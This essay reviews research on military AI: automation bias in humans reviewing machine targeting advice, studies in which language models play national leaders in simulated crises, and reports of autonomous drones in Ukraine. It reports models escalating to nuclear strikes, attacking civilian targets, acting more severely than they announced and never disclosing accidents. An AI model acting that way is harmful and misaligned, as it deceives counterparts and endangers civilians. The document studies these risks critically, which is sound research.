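The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide before following the AI, but Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to rely on. Holbrook's participants also weren't told whether their earlier answers had been right, so they couldn't learn that the robot's advice was useless. The researchers say they weren't trying to model real targeting procedures. Their result is most relevant to reviewers who see the machine's conclusion but not the evidence behind it. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist quoted in Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?*, expects operators to become dependent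 on information from systems whose workings they can't understand.

A reviewer also can't check a target that never appears on the screen. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks distinguishes ordinary automation bias, in which the commander sees several targets and gives too much weight to the machine's top recommendation, from a system that narrows the choices before the commander sees them. The aircraft test couldn't measure the second problem, because participants always gave their own answer first.

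### Less time for each answer

The evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI software. They had limited time for half of the images.

The software made the experts more accurate overall and offset some of the harm from time pressure. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right without the software gave a wrong answer after it made a mistake. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the software, because experts who estimate the same image twice don't always give the same answer.

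Time pressure didn't make such reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Researchers often measure the influence of advice as

**weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)**

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees the software's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. If the true figure is 20%, the advice has also made a correct estimate wrong. Rosbach and colleagues found that the software had nearly as much influence as the experts' own first estimates, and that its influence grew under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on it less.

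Time pressure may therefore not lead reviewers to approve more bad recommendations, but it may move their own estimates further towards the machine's when its advice is a number, such as the expected civilian deaths from a strike. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. In the aircraft test, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown.

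### Ten times as many recommendations

The longest time limit in the aircraft test was ten seconds. A real reviewer might get much longer, depending on how many recommendations arrive and how many people are on duty. Reviewing 200 recommendations for ten minutes each takes about 33 staff hours, which four or five people can manage in a day. If the machine produces 2,000 and the staff stays the same, each recommendation gets one minute. Spending ten minutes on each would take 333 hours, or about 42 people on eight-hour shifts.

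Armies buy AI systems partly so that they need fewer people. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an Army corps using an American system called Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. It also quotes the American admiral Brad Cooper, who promised in March 2026 that people will always make the final decision to shoot, and said that AI cuts work that took hours or days to seconds. Both can be true, but promising that a person will decide doesn't guarantee how much time that person will have.

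Suppose 5% of the recommendations are wrong and a reviewer with ten minutes for each one catches 80% of the errors. Among 200 recommendations, ten are wrong and the reviewer misses two. Among 2,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong, and a reviewer with one minute for each who catches only 40% of the errors misses 60. Even a reviewer who still caught 80% would miss 20. The detection rates are invented, but the example shows that more mistakes get through as volume increases, even when reviewers are as careful as before.

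Reviewers could divide the time unevenly. If they spent ten minutes on each of the 100 most dangerous recommendations, they would have about 32 seconds for each of the other 1,900. This seems better than spending one minute on each, provided someone can quickly pick out the dangerous ones. If the same software picks them, a mistake in its first judgement may also keep a dangerous recommendation from getting a longer review.

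Better software makes fewer errors but can make reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The better system can still let fewer errors through. If the error rate falls from 5% to 1% and the share that reviewers catch falls from 50% to 20%, the errors that get through fall from 25 to 8 per thousand recommendations, although reviewers now catch only 2 errors instead of 25.

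### Remedies and what they cost

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend reducing the bias through training, design and better procedures. These proposals are hard to judge because few of the experiments gave a remedy to some reviewers and not others. The West Point study supports training, but it compared two existing groups. The Israeli experiments did test explanations. These made people trust the machine about as much as they trusted human officers, but the published summaries don't report whether reviewers caught more errors. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite in the West Point study favours designs that make people verify the machine's output independently. It warns that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

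None of these experiments tested required reasons, a second reviewer or planted false recommendations, so there is no measured benefit to set against their cost. The cost in time is easy to estimate. If reviewers already spend one minute on each of 2,000 recommendations, or 33 hours in total, the extra time would be roughly:

| Remedy | Assumed extra work | Extra staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Courses before deployment | None during the shift |
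| Explanations | 15 seconds of reading each | 8 hours |
| Required reasons | 30 seconds of writing each | 17 hours |
| Second reviewer | One more minute each | 33 hours |
| Planted false recommendations | One for every 20 real ones | 1 hour 40 minutes |

Requiring a written reason could make reviewers open the video and look, but they could also just write "target confirmed" 2,000 times. Unless the unit adds staff, writing the reason takes up half of the minute a reviewer had for looking at the video.

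A second reviewer helps most when the two work separately. If each catches 60% of the errors independently, together they catch 84%. But if either can block a strike, and each wrongly blocks 5% of the correct recommendations, together they wrongly block almost 10%. The benefit also depends on having the extra 33 hours of staff time. Without it, each reviewer gets 30 seconds, and if each then catches only 35% of the errors, the pair catches 58%, slightly less than the 60% that one person catches in a full minute. The benefit is probably smaller still if the second reviewer can see that the first has already approved.

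Planting false recommendations looks like the most worthwhile of these remedies, mainly because it lets a commander measure how well the review is working. Airport security similarly shows screeners images of weapons that aren't in the bag. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. The planted errors have to resemble the machine's real ones, which is difficult when nobody knows what those are. The unit also needs a reliable way to stop a planted target from reaching a weapon after a reviewer has approved it.

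### What laboratory tasks leave out

Participants in the aircraft test had to give an answer before seeing any advice, but an analyst using a targeting system usually sees the recommendation first. Answering first may make people more willing to defend their own view, so the test could underestimate automation bias. Having real reviewers answer first could also be useful, though it would take up much of the time the system saves. Half of the advice in these tests was wrong, whereas a reviewer whose system is wrong once in a hundred times may have stopped checking its advice by the time it makes an error.

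The experiments barely test the effects of fatigue. The cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes, and nobody tested them at the end of a night shift or after a week of night shifts. Working with a faulty system for a long period may also do lasting damage to a reviewer's judgment. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.

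Most of the tasks also leave out rank. A lieutenant may doubt a recommendation but know that the colonel wants 200 targets by morning. The War on the Rocks commentary blames this kind of institution, which rewards speed and treats judgement as an obstacle, more than it blames the software. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* examined the machine's apparent rank in a small experiment with 32 civilians who guided simulated aircraft, but it offers little evidence about how reviewers respond when their own commander wants quick approval.

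No participant in these experiments could kill anyone by answering wrongly. Holbrook and colleagues reminded theirs that mistakes could kill children, and those who had first identified civilians were less willing to reverse their answer than those who had first identified enemies. Real responsibility for deaths might make reviewers even more cautious, unless they expect others to blame the machine. Fear for their own lives can make them more willing to attack. A ship's crew may die if they reject a correct warning, while someone reviewing a planned strike from a safe office risks little by rejecting a doubtful target. The laboratory results are therefore a better guide to how people review planned strikes than to how they respond when their own lives are in danger.

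## Simulated crises played by language models

In the experiments on human reviewers, researchers usually decided beforehand what the machine would recommend, but in a real crisis a language model would produce the recommendation itself. Researchers have language models play national leaders in invented crises to find out what the models might recommend, or do if they had the authority.

### How such a study works

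Several later studies build on the design of *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Copies of one language model play the leaders of eight invented countries named after colours. On each of 14 simulated days, every leader receives a description of the situation, writes private reasoning and chooses up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranges from trade agreements through cyberattacks to a nuclear strike. Another model then summarises the consequences. The instructions tell the models that their actions have real-world consequences and don't mention a simulation.

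The researchers then turn the actions into an escalation score. Each action scores between −2 points, for example for starting peace negotiations, and 60 for a nuclear attack, according to Elbaum and Panter (2025), who reused the design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. Thirty peace negotiations would therefore cancel out one nuclear attack, so a low total doesn't rule one out.

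Rivera and colleagues tested five models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated in some form, often suddenly. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the usual training on human ratings of its answers escalated the most.

Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US-China wargame without nuclear options. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. Newer models have superseded those tested in both studies, so the studies are now more useful for their methods than as a guide to current systems.

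### Three models with nuclear weapons

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in all.

Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. They had 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions in words.

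The game also included accidents. When a model chose an action at least as severe as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing that action with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident was told that it was unintended.

The models sometimes fought less hard, but none chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action they chose was to send all forces back to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of their decisions.

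The rules rewarded this behavior. The side that chose the more severe action in a turn generally gained territory, and it gained more when the difference in severity was larger. A concession therefore lost territory unless the other side conceded at least as much. The briefings also discouraged concessions, for example by warning that backing down would make allies defect. So the absence of concessions is only weak evidence that these models can't recommend one.

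In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached or passed the level of a limited nuclear strike. The count includes two actions higher up the scale that only threaten an attack on cities, so actual nuclear strikes may have occurred in somewhat fewer games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because an accident made its choice more severe. In one of those two games, GPT-5.2 had ordered several nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident turned them into an attack on cities.

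Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions that were followed by another turn, and the opponent reduced its level of force after 25% of them.

Announcements didn't reliably predict actions either. When Claude chose an action of low severity, it matched the announcement 84% of the time. At higher levels, Claude usually acted more severely than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adjust.

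Accidents occurred in 18 of the games. Payne invited the models to consider telling the other side about an accident, but none did, and they interpreted their opponents' accidents as deliberate. This is the most relevant of Payne's results to a flash war, because admitting a mistake is one of the few ways to stop an exchange that neither side wanted.

### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games had no deadline, although they stopped after 40 turns at the latest. The other 12 ended after 12 to 20 turns at most, and the side with more territory then won. The win figures below leave out the games that models played against themselves:

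| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 (75%) | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 (33%) | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 (38%) | 183 | 180 |

Claude lost more often in games with a deadline, largely because GPT-5.2 behaved differently in them. GPT-5.2 won all three deadline games between the two models. Claude's own actions were slightly more severe with a deadline than without one, so its lower win rate does not mean that deadlines made it more cautious.

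Only GPT-5.2 became much more severe under a deadline. Its average action on Payne's scale rose from about the level of a full-scale conventional assault (80) to somewhere between moving nuclear weapons forward (175) and exploding one as a warning (250). It reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

Part of the rise in the average may be due to shorter games, since Payne's games lasted 22 turns on average without a deadline and 11 with one. A model that chooses an action numbered 80 on every turn but the last, and one numbered 850 on the last, averages about 119 over 20 turns but 157 over ten. However, the most severe action GPT-5.2 took in a game also rose, from a median of 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, although it had fewer turns to reach a high level.

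In one game, GPT-5.2 and Claude competed for mineral deposits, and the winner after 15 turns would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

The games with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended ones, which were about the loyalty of allies and the rise of a rival power. In two of the four stories with deadlines, the model's country faced destruction or its government faced overthrow, and one of them included the statement that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The contest over minerals is the better test of the deadline's effect, because nobody's survival was at stake, but GPT-5.2 played it only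 twice with a deadline.

Payne also writes that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds under a story in which survival required striking first but no deadline was in force. This would be good evidence that the deadline itself affected the model's behavior, but his list of open-ended games doesn't include that story, and he gives no figures for it.

This kind of deadline limited the number of turns, but the models could reason about the last turn for as long as they could about the first. It also meant that an attack on the last turn could not bring retaliation, whereas a real government could still face retaliation after a deadline. None of these studies tested what happens when a model has less time to reason.

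The result is better evidence of how models respond to a last chance to act. The general staffs of 1914 also feared that they would soon be too late. Fast weapons can create more such moments, for instance when a missile launcher will be out of reach in ten minutes. A model that seems restrained in ordinary tests might recommend much harsher action if its instructions present the situation as a last chance, so tests of models used as military advisers should include deadlines.

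### The same question five times

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that also builds planning software for the American military, asked models for one decision at a time, with no opponent or scoring. Experts in international relations wrote 151 situations, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis. The researchers varied which country had to decide and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

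In the questions about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers in the nuclear category ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

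This looks very different from Payne's games, in which nuclear strikes were common. One reason is that a long game has more decisions that could lead to a strike. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 32 decisions. If each decision carried a 2% chance of a nuclear strike, independently of the others, 48% of games would include at least one. The rest of the difference may come from having an opponent, or from rules that rewarded the more severe action.

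The answers were also inconsistent. All five answers to a question about escalation agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this in 42% of cases and Gemini in 13%. Gemini was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

The country being advised affected the models' recommendations more than the added sentences did. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies. For example, the models often mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

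Sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Everything else stayed the same, so this test isolates the effect of such wording better than Payne's does. The result suggests that alarming language alone doesn't explain how much GPT-5.2 changed in his games, although a model may respond differently over a long contest than to a single question.

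A model that is cautious about escalation isn't necessarily cooperative on other issues. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. An armed force that tests a model only on crises would not learn whether it cooperates on arms control.

### Strikes on civilian targets

The studies by Rivera, Payne and Jensen measured escalation, which reveals little about whether attacks are lawful. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted Rivera's design to examine which targets models attack. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 simulations of a 14-turn air war with six countries. The 30 possible actions included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals, and five on dual-use targets such as railway stations, which serve both civilians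 and armed forces.

Llama attacked at least one civilian target in 67% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in 17%. The rates for individual decisions were lower, because a simulation contained up to 252 actions, with six countries each choosing up to three a turn. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, about 1.4% of that maximum, whereas choosing at random would have produced 42. The models avoided civilian targets most of the time. But a low rate is not enough, because deliberately bombing even one hospital that is still a civilian site is a war crime.

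Drinkall also used past attacks to estimate how many civilians each kind of strike would kill, for example 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. Among the civilian and dual-use strikes the models chose, the average estimated death toll per strike rose from about 17 in the first four turns to about 28 in the last five. A test with only one decision would not show this increase, but a commander might consult a model for weeks.

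Dual-use strikes, which can be lawful, were far more common than strikes on civilian targets, at about 15 to 17 per simulation. Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute numbers. That comparison shows that an armed force's choice of model affects how often it will be advised to carry out an unlawful attack.

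### Fifty words and a setting

Wording can also make models less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter tested this in Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model whose developers had done little to train it to avoid harm. They ran ten simulations for each version, all starting without a conflict.

The researchers first changed the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's word choices. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. They then returned it to 1 and changed the instructions. Adding a short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. Asking the model to write down how it could pursue its goals while avoiding unwanted reactions reduced the score by 28%, and asking it to write about ways to de-escalate reduced the score by 57%.

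The request to write about de-escalation added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800. It eliminated nuclear attacks, which had averaged 0.08 per country in each simulation, or about six in total over the ten runs. The conflicts still grew over the 14 days, but more slowly.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested only one small model in one scenario, which is too little to support that conclusion, and they didn't measure whether the countries still achieved their other goals. A low temperature makes a model's answers more predictable but not better, so if its most likely answer is to attack, it will recommend an attack nearly every time.

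Their results do show that the person who writes the instructions has a lot of influence. A government worried about escalation can ask for ways to avoid it, and one that wants to look tough can write instructions closer to Payne's briefings. Since the instructions may stay in use for months, the person who wrote them may affect a recommendation more than the officer who reads it during a crisis.

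### How realistic are the games?

Critics can object that the models may be playing a game. The countries are fictional, the moves come from a list, and nobody dies. A model trained on Cold War strategy books and war stories may continue that kind of story, even if it would give a real president different advice.

Payne replies that the Cold War setting can't have determined the results, because the three models behaved very differently with the same briefings. This is a good answer for the differences between the models, but not for what they had in common. If no model ever conceded anything, the setting and the scoring may well be the reason. Some of the differences may also come from the script. Gemini wrote about using its reputation for unpredictability as a tool, but the briefing for one of the leaders gave him that reputation, whichever model played him.

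The games' simplified conflicts may also encourage any player to escalate. Rivera and colleagues cite research finding that wargames with heavy computer automation led to nuclear use more often. One proposed explanation is that such games leave out the moral weight of killing people and other harms that are hard to put into numbers.

To find out whether models are more dangerous than people, researchers need to have people play the same game. Lamparth and colleagues did this, but Payne, Drinkall, and Jensen and colleagues did not. Human players can be aggressive too. In Lin-Greenberg's wargame, all three teams that lost a crewed aircraft proposed military strikes. Because no people played under Payne's rules, nobody knows whether people would have conceded more often than the models.

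Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Such variation makes it risky to describe a model as consistently hawkish or restrained. The problem remains serious because real users will also word their questions differently and may not know which wording leads to a harsher answer.

### Advice and authority

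No state is known to have given a language model the authority these simulations give it. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Armed forces are instead buying language models to advise people. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, an American project in which language models are to draft operation plans and compare courses of action under human oversight.

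The experiments on human reviewers show that a person's ability to refuse bad advice protects only against errors the person notices. Omissions are especially hard to notice. If a planner asks a model for five ways to respond and none of them is a compromise, the president may never consider one. The tests that asked models single questions are more encouraging on this point than Payne's games, because models often recommended not escalating when that was one of the options. Requiring every set of options to include a concession and a delay would be a simple precaution.

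Another problem with using models as advisers is that their answers to the same question can vary. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. An official who asks five times and follows the majority would get that recommendation only about 6% of the time. An official who already wants to make the threat, and asks until the model agrees, would succeed within five attempts 67% of the time. Because asking again costs almost nothing, officials can easily repeat a question, either to get more reliable advice or to find support for a decision they have already made. A record of every answer would show which they had done.

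If the model acted by itself, its first answer would take effect, and even a small chance of an unlawful strike per decision would add up over a long crisis, as the small risks of many drone flights do. People who reviewed each decision could prevent some of those strikes. They could also telephone the other government after an accident, and none of Payne's models tried anything similar.

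## Drones and AI-assisted targeting in current wars

In current wars, armed forces have handed smaller decisions than those in Payne's games to simpler software. Some drones choose their own target after launch, with nobody watching. Other software lists buildings or people to attack, and officers approve or reject each entry.

### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

In a June 2026 New Scientist article, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a test from two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and switched to what he called "Terminator mode". In this mode, a drone's software searches a set area and attacks whatever it recognises as a target. The operators had no radio link or video, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). They later sent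 piloted drones to check the area and found what Kokhanovskyy described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

In the test, people chose the place and time, and software chose whom to attack. According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, Ukraine's defence ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and Kokhanovskyy said this was why nobody used the method on a large scale. It isn't publicly clear who approved the test or whether anyone granted an exemption from the ban.

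The evidence that the drones killed anyone is thin. Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* notes that nobody has released video or other direct proof of the attack. Two bodies and a wrecked truck show that some weapon hit them, but artillery and piloted drones were killing people on that front every day. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones and has said he would very much like to let his newer ones work without a human. Still, his account goes further than the best-known earlier case, a 2021 United Nations report that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone might have attacked by itself in Libya, where nobody confirmed any deaths.

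### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

In the second attack, on 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. Investigators had hardware from this attack to examine.

Ukrainian officials and drone experts told The New York Times that Russian operators had sent the drone to that particular petrol station. On arrival, it was supposed to find its own aim point, probably the propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. It never reached the station; The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that it failed to steer around a neighbouring building.

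People decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and the machine selected which part of it to hit. The lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". The deaths seem to have come from bad steering rather than a bad choice of target. A human pilot might have hit the same wall, but might also have seen people sheltering there and turned away.

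Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation, explains how the experts concluded that no person was steering the drone. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The Molniyas that investigators recovered had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They carried Jetson Orin minicomputers, made by the American company Nvidia. The data on the module was unencrypted, so the experts could read the stored terrain images, which the drone used to stay on course, and code listing the kinds of object it had been trained to attack.

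The code is the important evidence because a drone without an antenna could simply be following a route programmed before launch, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes. Reporters saw and photographed two wrecks, both from drones that had failed to explode, and the published photographs don't show the drone that killed three people. Nearly all the technical evidence comes from one side in the war. Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at CSIS, said the attack would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings hold up.

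Before the attack, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, had reported a Molniya with only a camera and a computer on board, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. On 3 July, he wrote that Russia had begun to use such drones widely around Zaporizhzhia. Taken together, this is strong evidence that Russia was flying drones there that could choose their own point of aim. The evidence that one of them did so on 6 July is weaker, because the drone exploded before reaching a target.

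Ukraine is running similar tests in Russian-occupied Crimea, its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said. Meduza knew of no deaths from those.

### What removed the operator

*Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ (2026)*, a Ukrainian study of Russian weapons, describes the steps by which a drone can take over from its pilot. First, the drone finds its way by comparing its camera picture with stored images of the ground. American cruise missiles did this in the 1980s, but a computer the size of a credit card is now enough. Next, the drone stays pointed at an object the operator has picked. With a better computer, it can detect and classify objects and ask the operator to confirm one. The last step is to stop asking for confirmation. The study argues that this requires no new hardware or software, so an army that has already bought drones that propose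 targets can remove the operator by changing a rule.

The equipment is cheap at every step:

| Equipment | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| Molniya attack drone (plywood and foam) | $300 |
| Small Ukrainian attack drone | from $400 |
| Module that homes in on a target the pilot has chosen | $50 |
| Jetson Orin, which can run software that finds targets | several hundred dollars |

The Molniya's price comes from *Nga triển khai UAV nhựa xốp dùng AI*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh based on news agency reports. The electronics are cheap because they are mostly civilian goods. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that more than half of the AI-related parts recovered from Russian uncrewed systems came from companies based in the United States.

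Low cost is a very good explanation for why armies add guidance to drones. *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports Bondar's 2025 estimate that drones with guidance often need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. At $400 a drone and $50 a guidance module, the cost per target falls from at least $3,200 to $900 or less. But the pilot can still choose the target, so this saving is not a reason to remove the pilot's choice. A computer that finds targets by itself costs about as much as a whole Molniya drone, so an army that only wanted the cheapest possible drone would leave it out.

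Molfar and AIN also argue that mass production lets Russia do without human control even if the software is wrong 25% of the time, because the number of drones makes up for the errors. If a Molniya with its computer costs $600, a hundred of them cost $60,000, and 75 go for the right kind of object. That may satisfy a commander who ignores the homes that the other 25 may hit. The argument is plausible, but it is inferred from prices and technology, not from Russian orders or plans.

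Radio jamming is a better explanation for autonomy in drones. Both armies jam satellite navigation and the signals between drones and pilots. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* calls this one of the main reasons for developing autonomous systems. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia gave another of its drones, the V2U, camera navigation because jamming had made satellite navigation unreliable.

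A jammed drone doesn't always have to choose its own target. If the pilot loses the picture only in the last few hundred metres, the drone only needs to keep flying at the object the pilot has already picked. Both armies also use drones that trail a thin optical cable, which can't be jammed, so the pilot stays in control. The case for letting the drone choose is stronger when the link fails before the pilot can see any target. Molfar and AIN say that Russia lacks the satellite links or relay networks that would let pilots hunt moving vehicles far behind the front, so it needs weapons that can do this alone.

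A drone that sends no signals is also harder to notice. Soldiers and civilians in Ukraine carry detectors that pick up the radio traffic between a drone and its pilot, but Beskrestnov warned that such a detector "no longer saves you" from the new Molniya. Avoiding detection is useful even where nobody is jamming, but an army must give up contact with the drone to do it.

The operators in both attacks lacked a working picture, and speed played almost no part. A Molniya flies at 80 kilometres an hour at most and would need more than 20 minutes to cover its full range of 30 kilometres. The quadcopters near Bakhmut took about ten minutes to fly three to five kilometres, roughly the speed of a bicycle. Even in the final 500 metres, a pilot with a working picture would have about 22 seconds to call off an attack by a drone flying at the Molniya's top speed.

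Speed matters more in defence against drones. Russia launched around 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, and these leave defenders much less time to react than the older propeller-driven ones. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Ukraine's rules require that person, although the Octopus interceptor reportedly works without one. If the need for speed removes human operators from one type of weapon, that weapon will probably be the interceptor, just as speed removed them from ships' guns.

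A shortage of soldiers gives armies a reason to want one pilot to manage several drones. Charter97's *Украина задействует на передовой в два раза больше FPV-дронов, чем Россия* (2026), which relays an article in The Times, reports that Ukraine's defence ministry expects manufacturers to build seven million drones in 2026. More than 65% of them would be small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching their video. A serving soldier quoted in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) puts the FPV drones alone at eight to nine million. On the lower count, Ukraine could fly about 12,500 FPV drones a day. If each took a pilot half an hour, the flying would fill some 780 eight-hour shifts a day, which a large army can manage. Crews also transport, arm and repair the drones, but autonomy in the air doesn't relieve them of that work.

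It doesn't take crews far from danger either. The Bakhmut crews still had to launch within a few kilometres of the Russians, although they could take cover as soon as the drones had left. Russian engineers have fitted some Molniyas with Starlink satellite terminals so that a pilot can fly them from much farther away, which protects the pilot without automating any decisions. *Ukrainian Military Offers Lessons Learned to NATO (Part Three)* (Kuzio, 2026) presents danger near the front mainly as a reason for using ground robots to bring supplies and fetch the wounded, jobs that don't involve choosing targets.

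### Why most drones still have an operator

The share of drones that can choose their own targets is uncertain but evidently small. In March 2026, KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* described military AI in Ukraine as still mainly human-in-the-loop. Ukraine's defence ministry says that AI-guided strikes have risen tenfold this year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. Without the starting figure, the increase doesn't show how common these strikes are. If AI guided 0.5% of strikes last year, it would now guide about 5%, assuming the total hasn't changed. The ministry's count also includes drones that only home in on a target a pilot has chosen.

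The AURA AI module for the Kolibri FPV drone, which came onto the Ukrainian market in autumn 2026, is an example of what units are buying. It finds vehicles and marks them with a rectangle on the pilot's screen. The drone attacks after the pilot confirms, and can then finish the attack even if jamming cuts the link, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*. The module's maker advertises it as a way to show pilots targets they would otherwise miss. Two brigades tested it in combat before it went on sale.

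One reason for keeping the pilot is the official ban. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose regiment was not involved in the Bakhmut test, told New Scientist that his unit never lets drones select and attack targets by themselves, citing the law of war. But Kokhanovskyy says officials are discussing a looser rule with manufacturers. If the ban were the only obstacle, we would expect attacks without a pilot to spread quickly once the ministry relaxed the ban.

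Commanders have practical doubts as well. An expert interviewed by UNN gives the example of a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone, develops a fault on the way and becomes a danger to its own side or to civilians. Near the front, friendly and enemy soldiers may be a few hundred metres apart and wear similar clothes, so a unit can use an order to attack everything in an area only where it is sure that none of its own people are there. Nobody knows how well the quadcopters in the Bakhmut test chose targets compared with pilots, according to Ars Technica's account, relayed in UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*. Anthony King, who studies war at the University of Exeter, thinks human control is still more effective.

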